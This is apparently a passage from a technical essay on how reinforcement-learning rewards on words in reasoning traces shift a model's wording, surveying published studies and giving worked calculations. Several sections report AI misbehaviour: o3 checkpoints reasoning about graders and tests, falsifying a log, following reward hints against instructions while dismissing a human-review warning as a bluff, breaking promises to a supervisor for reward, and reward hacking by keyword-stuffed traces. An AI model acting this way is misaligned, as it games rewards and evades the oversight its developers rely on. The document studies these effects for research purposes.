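Groups with a mention partly make up for this. A single mention gets an advantage of +2.65 in a group of 8 rollouts and +7.94 in a group of 64. When 1% of rollouts contain a mention, the average push across all groups is about 0.026 for groups of 8 and 0.067 for groups of 64, compared with 0.099 in the limit of very large groups. With groups of 8, going from 1% to 50% takes about 44 units of time instead of 20. Starting from 10%, the difference is small, about 6 units instead of 5, because 57% of groups of 8 then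 contain both kinds of rollout.

Without normalisation, group size hardly affects the average update to θ. With 8 rollouts, the average update is seven-eighths of its large-group value if the baseline is the group's mean, and equal to the large-group value if each rollout's baseline is the mean of the others. Small groups make progress more erratic, with θ staying still for long stretches before a group moves it.

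Some developers discard groups whose rewards are all the same and sample new ones to replace them. If only the mention caused rewards to differ, and 1% of responses contained it, developers would have to sample about thirteen groups of 8 for each one they kept. The mention rate would then rise in fewer steps, but each step would take far more compute.

### Competing with right answers

In practice rollouts also differ in whether they get the answer right. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q, the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer, the bonus is simply added, and mentioning permission has no effect on correctness. The variance of the rewards is now the sum of two parts, and GRPO's push in a large group becomes

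$$\frac{b\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{q(1-q) + b^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose half the answers are correct (q = 0.5), the bonus is b = 0.2, and 10% of responses contain the mention (p = 0.1). Correctness contributes 0.25 to the variance of the rewards and the bonus only 0.0036, so the standard deviation used to divide the rewards depends almost entirely on correctness. The push toward the mention is 0.036. If the bonus were the only reward, the push would be 0.3, about 8 times stronger. Raising the mention rate from 1% to 50% takes about 270 units of training time, compared with about 20 for the bonus alone.

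As long as correctness accounts for most of the variance in reward, the push is nearly proportional to the bonus b, so halving the bonus nearly doubles the time a mention takes to spread. The push is stronger on problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails, because q(1 − q) is small. With the same bonus and mention rate, the push is 0.080 at q = 0.95 and 0.155 at q = 0.99. A mention would therefore spread fastest on these problems, which teach the model least about getting the answer right.

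A mention may also change the chance of a right answer. If traces with the mention are right with probability q₁ and traces without it with probability q₀, then b + q₁ − q₀ replaces b in the push without normalisation. If considering permission lowers accuracy by five percentage points, as in the earlier example, a bonus of 0.05 leaves the mention's frequency unchanged, and a smaller bonus makes the mention rarer. A correctness gate reduces b to b·q₁.

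Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, arrive at the same comparison for a different behaviour. They trained reasoning models to skip the reasoning trace on easy problems by giving a bonus, δ, to every response that skipped it. By their analysis, training makes the model more likely to skip the trace on a problem only if its accuracy without a trace, plus δ, exceeds both its accuracy with a trace and the starting model's accuracy. On hard problems, skipping the trace lowers accuracy by more than δ, so the model keeps reasoning.

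*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measured one such link between wording and correctness in the open model Qwen3-8B, using 20 responses to each of 256 training questions and a reward that depended only on the answer. A judge scored how much each response reads like thinking. Within groups of five responses, the correct ones ranked on average 3.0 percentile points higher on this score than the incorrect ones. The difference is small, but it recurs across many groups.

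The paper then computed the GRPO gradient on those responses, took a single optimizer step and measured how an internal activation associated with thinking had changed. A developer could test a planned bonus in the same way, by comparing the probability of a mention before and after one step. This would measure the bonus's initial effect on a real model, which the idealised calculation cannot do.

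### Rewards and charges that researchers have tracked

The clearest published account of a model learning to produce rewarded text concerns format. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to reason about places, with a reward of 1 for output in the required format and 0 otherwise. The share of outputs in that format rose quickly to nearly all of them, while the accuracy reward kept climbing until near the end of training. Like the simplest reward for a mention, a format reward depends only on whether something is present. But a format is easier to learn than mentioning a concept, because the same tags in the same places suit every question. Prompts also usually ask for the tags, so the starting rate can be high, and the table above shows how much faster a rewarded behavior spreads when it is.

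For words inside a reasoning trace, the nearest evidence comes from charges, not bonuses. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, wanted models to stop second-guessing answers they already had. They counted thirteen words and phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "check" and "but", and used the reward

$$r = r_o\,\bigl(1 - \alpha_1 f_{\text{words}} - \alpha_2 f_{\text{length}}\bigr)$$

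This is a correctness gate with penalties instead of a bonus. Each f ranges from 0 to 1 and increases the more a trace exceeds the correct traces for the same problem in listed words or in tokens. The weight α₁ is 0.05 for traces with up to 40 listed words, 0.1 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80, and α₂ is 0.2 minus α₁.

Yu and colleagues plotted the average count of words such as "wait" on five mathematics benchmarks during training. The count and the length of the responses fell gradually, while accuracy rose. The gradual fall is consistent with the words having been common from the start. Two traces for the same problem seldom contain the same number of "wait"s, so nearly every group with several right answers includes traces with different counts to compare. Training therefore avoids the slow start that occurs when a rewarded mention is rare.

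Their tests of different weights bear on the calculation too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each of three total weights:

| Total weight of the charges | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in response length | −9.5% | −21.7% | −30.7% |

The effect is nearly proportional to the weight, as expected when the push is not normalised. Yu and colleagues trained without normalisation, using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by anything. The agreement is only suggestive, because the table has one run per weight and measures length rather than words. The main run, with a weight of 0.2, ended with responses 53.1% shorter, so 100 steps had produced less than half of the eventual change.

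The same reward failed when Yu and colleagues switched from RLOO to GRPO. Responses became 65.2% shorter and accuracy dropped by 2.71 points, whereas with RLOO it had risen by 5.81. They attribute this to GRPO's tendency to collapse under rewards based on length. The cause could be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When all the answers in a group are right, the rewards differ only through the penalties, which have a total weight of 0.2, and a rough calculation puts the standard deviation at about 0.04. GRPO would make those differences about 24 times larger. The model would then learn a small bonus quickly but get worse at whatever the bonus leaves out.

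Counting the listed words also exaggerates the change in how the model writes, because shorter text has room for fewer of them. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem in 1,479 tokens with 8 of the listed words, while the original model used 9,713 tokens and 115 of the words. The count fell by 93%, but the density fell only from 11.8 to 5.4 per thousand tokens. Removing the length penalty would not fully separate the two effects, because responses still became 29.6% shorter with the word penalty alone.

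### Mellum2's charge on "wait"

The software company JetBrains adapted this penalty for Mellum2, a model for programming assistance. Its Thinking version writes a reasoning trace, while its Instruct version is meant to answer directly. During an early reinforcement-learning run, the Instruct version began to reason at length inside its answers, without the tags that mark a trace. In one mathematics response, it repeatedly wrote "wait" as it tried and rejected one possibility after another.

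Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe the remedy in the *Mellum 2 Technical Report*. They listed words and phrases that tend to accompany such reasoning, including "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me think", and counted them in each response. If the answer was right, they multiplied its reward by a factor that shrank in three tiers as the count grew. Removing one "wait" therefore raised the reward only if it moved the response into a tier with a smaller penalty. They applied the penalty only to tasks where such words did not belong in the output, and not to the Thinking model's reasoning.

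The production run with the charge lasted 500 steps, each with 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The table compares math rollouts sampled near the end of training with and without the charge.

| Listed words | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Per rollout | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |

With the charge, the count is about twelve times lower and the density about three and a half times lower. Dividing the count by the density suggests that responses averaged roughly 9,700 characters without the charge and 2,900 with it, so shorter responses account for about half of the twelvefold difference on a logarithmic scale. JetBrains wanted short answers, so the reduction in length was a success for it.

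The comparison is weak evidence about speed because it shows where two runs ended up, not when they diverged. The production run could have lost most of its "wait"s by step 50 or by step 450. The comparison also concerns an Instruct model, and the words were part of a response that should have contained no extended reasoning. A model with a separate trace might lose them more slowly if it needs them to solve the problem. Kojic and colleagues do establish that a crude word count, with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, can keep a set of words rare through a full-scale training run.

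### A reward term left out and put back

Work on voice assistants does include a bonus for a positive behaviour, but it rewards the timing of an action rather than a mention. Li and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to think while a user is still speaking in *Never Stop Thinking*. If someone asks about "the weather in Denver" and goes on talking, the assistant can look up the forecast before the sentence ends. Li and Shi measured how often it acted this early on requests that name the subject near the start.

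Before reinforcement learning, the assistant made the early lookup in 100% of these episodes. The first version of the reward was mainly for correct answers, but it also gave 0.4 for an early lookup on requests that needed one tool and nothing on requests that needed two. After training with this reward, the assistant made the early lookup in 21% of episodes. Li and Shi then raised the bonus to 0.5, applied it to both kinds of request and trained again. The share was then 61%, and the lookup typically came 3 seconds before the user finished. Both trained models answered 80% of the streaming tasks correctly.

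The 21% and 61% figures appear to come from separate training runs, each starting from a model that nearly always looked things up early. If so, the larger bonus slowed or limited a decline rather than causing a rise from 21% to 61%. The speed is still notable because the recipe has only 50 steps, each with 24 scenarios and 6 rollouts per scenario. That makes 7,200 rollouts, compared with about two million for Mellum2's Instruct run.

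The one-choice calculation does not explain the decline well. If every rollout includes an early lookup, the rollouts in a group don't differ in this respect, so neither giving nor withholding a bonus can change the policy. A few rollouts may have lacked an early lookup from the start, and training may have amplified these exceptions. A general tendency to wait could also have spread from other tasks, since the same training rewarded the assistant for waiting for all the options in multiple-choice questions and penalized it for talking too much before the user had finished a simple request. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so its mention rate can change even on prompts where the reward for mentions has no effect.

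Li and Shi conclude that the reward's weights determine where a behaviour settles. Their result fits that view, but they trained only one model with the restored term, and the behaviour may not have settled by the time the run stopped after 50 steps. The practical implication is that a bonus for a mention the model already makes resists a decline only once some rollouts leave the mention out.

### What a step count depends on

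None of these step counts applies to another run without adjustment. The learning rate sets how far one step moves the weights, so in the idealised model doubling it halves the number of steps. Kojic and colleagues used a peak learning rate of one millionth, while Li and Shi used 0.0005, which is 500 times higher. That ratio alone is not enough to convert step counts between the two runs, because Li and Shi trained only a small set of added weights and used a different optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Mellum2's optimizer, AdamW, divides each change by the recent size of the gradients, so if every reward in a run were ten times smaller, the steps would stay about the same size.

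Developers also vary the learning rate within a run. Mellum2's rose linearly over the first 50 steps, which together moved the weights about as far as 25 steps at the full rate. Raising the rate can save time, but raising it too far can damage the model. In an earlier stage of Li and Shi's project, where the assistant learned from a larger model, it almost stopped producing text at a learning rate of 0.0001, so they used 0.000015 instead.

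A developer can avoid converting units by timing the first doubling. If the mention rate takes 100 steps to go from 1% to 2%, then by this calculation it will take about 230 more to reach 50% when the mention accounts for most of the variance in large GRPO groups, and about 110 more when correctness does or when there is no normalisation. A measured curve far from both estimates would suggest that something else was driving the change, such as an effect of the mention on accuracy.

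The starting mention rate has the largest influence on how quickly a mention spreads, but an average across prompts can misrepresent it. An average of 10% could mean that the model mentions permission in a tenth of its rollouts on every prompt, or that it always does so on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, rollouts in the same group never differ in whether they mention permission, so any change in the mention rate has to come from something other than comparing them. False positives from the detector can also make a rare mention look common.

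Training for longer does not help if the model practically never makes the mention at the start, because the bonus has nothing to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with AdaptThink, which rewards skipping the reasoning trace, because their models never skipped it under ordinary sampling. They made half the rollouts begin with the tag that ends the trace and the other half with a common opening word such as "Alright". The training formula then weights each forced opening by the ratio of its probability under the policy to one half. This keeps the average update close to what ordinary sampling would give, but guarantees examples of skipping in every batch. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53% shorter on average over three mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. To reward a mention, a developer could similarly begin some traces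 with a sentence about permission.

The KL penalty has little effect on the early rise in the mention rate and more on where the rate stops. In the one-choice model, with the form of penalty that GRPO uses, the average pull back towards the reference is β(p − p₀), where p₀ is the reference's mention rate. The pull is zero at the start, when p equals p₀. With q = 0.5, b = 0.2, β = 0.04 and a starting rate of 1%, the push is still about 20 times the pull when the mention rate reaches 2%. The two balance at a mention rate of about 90%, compared with about 50% if β is 0.2 and over 99% if β is 0.001. If the developer periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy, as DeepSeek-AI did, p₀ rises with each replacement, and so does the rate at which push and pull balance.

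Training without the KL penalty doesn't always work. Mellum2 was trained without one, but when Li and Shi tried this, their assistant ended up repeating the tags around its input and stopped speaking, so they kept a KL weight of 0.1.

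## How does training change a model's words when nobody intends it?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's wording whether or not anyone intends it, so when the mention rate rises after a developer adds a trace reward, some of the rise might have happened without the reward. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one such unintended change, in which its models began mentioning goblins more often.

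### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not look especially alarming at the time.

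The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the words were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was set by a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt told the model to be a playful mentor with a passion for science and critical thinking. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without the personality.

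The prompt explained part of this, but the mentions had also become more frequent from one release to the next, which suggested that training also contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

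That percentage is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not give the size of the difference in score. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the text around them. An output with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. The word would spread whether the reward favored the word itself or the playful writing around it.

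The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mention rate over training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The one-choice calculation suggests a reason. While a mention is rare, adding a fixed amount to its log-odds multiplies its rate by a fixed factor, whatever the starting rate. If training under the Nerdy prompt raised the log-odds of a goblin by the same amount everywhere, a rise from 0.5% to 5% with the prompt would go with a rise from about 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Goblin mentions could therefore grow by the same factor in ordinary conversations and still be very rare there.

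*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that goblin use in the released models rose 3,881.4% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality but fell 3.2% under the default one. These figures deserve some caution because they do not appear in the text of OpenAI's account. If they are right, the growth that OpenAI saw in training samples without the Nerdy prompt had not yet reached the default personality of the released product.

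The habit reached GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in its training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, and the next model picks up the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many texts that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

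The search shows that the data could have passed the habit on, but not how much of the spread came through the data and how much through the weights that Nerdy and ordinary conversations share. Separating the two would take a training run with the same rewards but no reused outputs, and OpenAI does not describe one.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered texts with creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's system prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

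All of this concerns answers. OpenAI counted goblins in what ChatGPT users read and gives no counts for reasoning traces. The case still bears on traces, because one set of weights writes both the trace and the answer, and a reward for a style of reasoning could pick up a stray word just as easily. It says little about how fast the word would spread there. A metaphor in a chat answer rarely decides whether the answer is right, whereas words in a trace may affect the outcome reward as well as the judge. (Whether a reward on answers alone alters traces is a separate matter, which belongs with the dispute over scoring reasoning.)

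### Text that comes with a high score

The push worked out earlier for a bonus applies to any phrase that happens to accompany a high reward. Before normalisation, a phrase that appears in a share p of rollouts gets a push of

$$\text{push} = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where the two averages are the rewards of rollouts with and without the phrase. The product is the covariance between the reward and the presence of the phrase. The difference in averages need not come from a deliberate bonus. A judge that likes playful answers also creates one if goblins turn up mostly in playful answers.

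Even a small difference in score can make a rare word common, given enough training. Suppose a judge's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and outputs that mention goblins score 0.02 higher on average. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the push is 0.1 × p(1 − p). In the scaled time units of the earlier table, a word that starts in one output in a thousand takes about 9,000 units to reach 1%, then only about 1,100 more to reach 50%. Goblin mentions in OpenAI's models went from a curiosity to a nuisance over several releases, which is at least consistent with this curve.

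This formula describes the prompts on which the reward applies. To explain spread, the calculation has to include the weights that different prompts share. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a preference B that they measure on separate questions. To a first approximation, one update with learning rate η changes B by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\,k_i$$

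where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout i, and $k_i$ is how steeply the log-probability of that rollout rises when the weights move in the direction that increases B. If the rollouts with high advantages tend to have positive k, B increases, even when none of them contains anything to do with B. Goblin metaphors under the Nerdy prompt would presumably have a positive k for goblin metaphors under any prompt.

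Kim and Choi tested an extreme case in which a small student model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. For the judge, they took a copy of the student's base model and made it prefer one animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the student trained on these scores with GRPO for 80 steps. They trained a second student from the same starting weights, with a judge that preferred another animal. They then measured how much the two students differed in the probabilities they gave to the two animals' names.

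The students' preferences shifted detectably towards their judges' animals in 18 of 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, counting one borderline case. Six of the 18 involved only numbers. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the judges. The effect was also small. In one example, the ratio of the two names' probabilities changed by about 7%. In four combinations where the preference shifted, the animals that the students chose in their answers barely changed.

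Both students in each of Kim and Choi's pairs changed for reasons unrelated to the animal, such as learning the format of the lists. This shared change varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect Kim and Choi wanted to measure. Comparing the two students separates that effect from the shared change, while comparing one student before and after training would have mixed them. To learn what a bonus for mentioning permission has done, a developer should likewise train a second copy without the bonus, from the same starting weights and on the same prompts, and compare the two copies.

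### What a reward for right answers does to wording

The wording of that second copy would change too, because an outcome reward also affects wording, as the rise of "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tracks such changes in the Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a trace. Putting an empty trace in the prompt makes the model go straight to its response. Three sizes of model were trained in this mode with a reward only for correct answers. The table shows how their responses on competition mathematics changed. Reflection words include "wait", "hmm" and "let me check".

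| Model | Reflection words per response | Tokens per response | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2,700 → 7,200 | 0.5 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 → 9.5 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 0.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2,500 → 4,700 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that longer responses account for only part of the increase. In the largest model, the words became ten times as common per response and almost four times as common per token, while accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. A developer who had also been rewarding that model for writing "let me check" might have attributed all of these increases to the reward.

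The one-step gradient test described earlier helps locate the cause. On the table's scale, 1 is the full distance between the 8-billion-parameter model's activations with and without a trace.

| How the update weighted the responses | Shift towards the thinking state |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
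| Every response weighted +1 | +0.0006 |

When the advantages are shuffled among the responses, the shift towards thinking goes away, so training on the model's own text is not enough to produce it. The shift depends on correct responses having high advantages and reading slightly more like thinking. The experiment took one training step on one model, using responses collected for the purpose, so it tests which direction training first moves the model, not how a whole run would go.

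In this case the reflection words seem to have come with a useful change in the model. As the trained 8-billion-parameter model generated text, the experimenters reset a small part of its activations, the part that best separates the two modes, to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy and reduced reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9 per response. Resetting an equally large part chosen for its overall variation removed 22% of the gain. Training had apparently reactivated a way of working that the model already had, and the reflection words were part of it.

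Training had made the model more likely to write the tag that ends a reasoning trace, although no reward had ever depended on it. In this mode the prompt has already closed the empty trace, so the tag has no use, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 responses. When the experimenters multiplied the weight changes from training by 1.5, the tag appeared in 6% of responses, and at a factor of 3 it appeared in 51%. It usually came about nine-tenths of the way through, where it would fall in a response with a real trace.

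### What a reward for short answers does to wording

A reward for brevity has the opposite effect on many of the same words. Yu and colleagues penalized their models directly for using "wait", whereas Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, used a reward that doesn't depend on which words the model uses. In the simplest version of their method, a right answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if the response is shorter than a target length. They also tried simply cutting off every response at 8,192 tokens and counting unfinished ones as wrong.

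Liu and colleagues tracked seven expressions, among them "wait", "alternatively", "however" and "recheck", while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Under every method they plotted, the expressions became rarer per token as responses got shorter, so the drop wasn't only due to there being less text. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the behaviours in the model's reasoning. Under one variant of the length reward, backtracking fell from over 30% of these behaviours to just above 10%, while verification and enumeration kept roughly the same shares. Later in training, the expressions became somewhat more frequent again although responses stayed short. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of more efficient reflection, but a keyword count can't establish that.

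An experiment with Qwen3-4B shows how a length penalty can make a model use "wait" less often. The experimenters trained the model on mathematics with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. On average, the longest correct rollout for a prompt used "wait" more often per token than the shortest correct one, so rewarding shorter rollouts also rewarded using "wait" less often. The word became rarer over training, as the formula predicts from this covariance.

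The training also affected tasks unrelated to mathematics. The experimenters gave the model multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed the model's choice, they checked whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. It did so more often after training with the length penalty. Shorter traces explained only part of this increase. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of it remained after allowing for length, and the experimenters found no convincing explanation for that remainder. The model also refused requests for help with fraud and deception more curtly, though its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

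Earlier research had instead found that length penalties made traces less open about hints. That research searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". On the same trained models, a judge found an increase in traces that presented the answer as depending on the hint. The word search counts a trace that mentions the professor but says it will ignore him, while the judge does not. Whether an unintended change appears as an increase or a decrease can therefore depend on the detector, which is a problem if the developer also uses that detector to decide whether a trace reward has worked.

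### Talk of tests and graders

Capability training can also change which subjects come up in a trace. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage of capability training that the reasoning model o3 went through before any safety training. No task in this stage was about alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Even so, the share of o3's traces on alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the stage. OpenAI first described the increase in September 2025, in joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

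Such remarks stayed at zero on tests of capability, so they did not spread to every kind of task, as mentions of goblins had threatened to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight from outside the task's story, such as wondering what the hidden tests might check. According to a judging model, metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario, where the model has a motive to falsify a log, it increased steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

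Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which were rare early on, also became more common and more often referred to oversight from outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after a lot of manual reading, and a list of keywords drawn up before training would have missed it. In the five scenarios they studied most closely, "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, came to appear more often than "OpenAI". The model used it loosely for things related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

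Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training for capability encourages metagaming because it helps a model earn reward across many tasks. This is plausible because a model that works out what the hidden tests check should pass more of them, even by honest means. Successful reward hacking remained very rare during this stage, so rewarded cheating is an unlikely cause. But they do not compare the rewards of rollouts with and without metagaming on the same task, the comparison that exposed the goblin reward. Until someone does, their explanation for the growth of metagaming remains a good hypothesis.

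There is also some doubt about what the traces mean. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical of the published transcripts, which are hard to read, with broken grammar and several incompatible guesses in a row. One scenario gives firmer evidence that the talk depends on the situation. In it, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. Talk of evaluation increased over training in this version but not when a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, whereas a mere habit of speech should have increased in both.

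The safety training that followed had uneven effects on metagaming. In a scenario with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell from 62.1% of samples at the end of capability training to 58.3% in the released o3. In the scenario with the deployment threshold, it more than doubled, from 23.5% to 54.5%. In the log scenario, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share of samples in which the model misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether training had reduced metagaming in the log scenario or had taught the model to stop writing such thoughts down.

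### From talk to sensitivity

A model could come to talk more about graders without changing what it does. In one of the scenarios above, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. Two other lines of work therefore looked at models' actions.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test in which the prompt contains a direct instruction and a stray field hinting that odd numbers earn the reward. The test measures how often the model follows the hint against the instruction. A late checkpoint from o3's capability training did so more often than an early one, and more often than the released o3. It did not follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously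 unreadable programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint after a warning that humans would review the reasoning in such cases, and in its reasoning it sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

A stray line about rewards in a prompt can look like a trap or a puzzle, and a model may act on what it takes the puzzle to be. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by keeping the grader out of the prompt. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who want another, and those for the second copy reversed the preferences. They then compared how often the two copies wrote in a given style. If the style is more common in the copy trained to believe that the grader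 rewards it, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

Across 14 coding evaluations, o3's checkpoints sided with the grader more as capability training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. So the model had not just become more responsive to anything the documents described.

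Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of coding style. In their setup, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but later finds that it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
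| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behavior. So before safety training, this checkpoint broke its promises by default and mostly kept them when it expected a reward. The experiment covers one model's development, and the released o3 had further training.

Deliberately training a model to misbehave in one way had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, although nobody had rewarded the trained model for following a grader's taste in code. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026),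 reports that a Kimi K2.5 model with similar training moved much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

The traces captured only some of this sensitivity. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took the action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader in the trace.

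## Does a rewarded mention become part of the reasoning?

A trace can mention a consideration without the answer depending on it. Suppose a user asks the model that repairs software to leave a configuration file alone. In one rollout the trace reads "The user didn't give me permission to touch the configuration, so I'll fix the parser instead", and the model edits the parser. In another it reads "I have considered permission", and the model edits the configuration file. A grader that searches for the word "permission" gives both traces the same score.

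In the first rollout, the model might well have edited the wrong file if it had not written the sentence. In the second, the sentence probably did not affect which file the model edited. A trace reward depends only on the text, which does not show what the model would have done without the mention.

### Paying for "therefore"

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions and tried several trace rewards. One, which was meant to encourage organised, step-by-step reasoning, had three parts plus a penalty for repetition.

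| Part | Share of the reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 50% | A trace longer than 20 characters |
| Keywords | 30% | Words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally" |
| Enumeration | 20% | A numbered list |

"I will guess option B." has 22 characters, so it earns half of the reward. This invented line should earn nearly all of it:

> 1. First, a spoon. 2. Then Tuesday. 3. Therefore, wool. 4. Finally, fog.

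The train calculation from the opening example contains none of the four words and no numbered list, so it would get about half marks.

Kansal and Jha report that this reward showed some early promise in making outputs more readable, but was often unstable and led to reward hacking, with reasoning that did nothing useful. They do not print a hacked trace or give the accuracy of a model trained with only this reward and the outcome reward. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with all their rewards at once, its accuracy fell from 70.86% to 55.21%. The keywords can't be the only cause of that drop, because accuracy also fell, to 68.03%, in a run without them that used an ordinary outcome reward and one other trace reward.

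The small group size may have made things worse. Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question. In a group of two, GRPO's formula gives the better-scoring rollout an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in their scores. So when both answers are right, one extra "therefore" can earn a rollout the same advantage as a right answer would earn over a wrong one.

### Detectors that are harder to satisfy

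The trace reward that Kansal and Jha kept is also a word list, but the list changes with the question. They built each question from a path through a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts that each link two things, such as a drug and a disease it treats. The reward depends mainly on how much of the path the trace mentions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of path words that appear in the trace}}{\text{number of path words}}$$

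The path reward includes a bonus for at least two matches and, again, a penalty for repetition. Kansal and Jha combined it with an outcome reward of 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy reached 82.20%, compared with 79.54% for the same outcome reward alone. The benefit depended on an earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, and with an ordinary outcome reward, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

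A model can learn to write "therefore" regardless of the question. To mention the diseases and drugs that connect a patient's symptoms to the right answer, it must either use some information about the solution or name a great many candidates. That probably explains why the list of these terms worked better. But coverage measures only whether the terms appear, not whether the trace connects them correctly.

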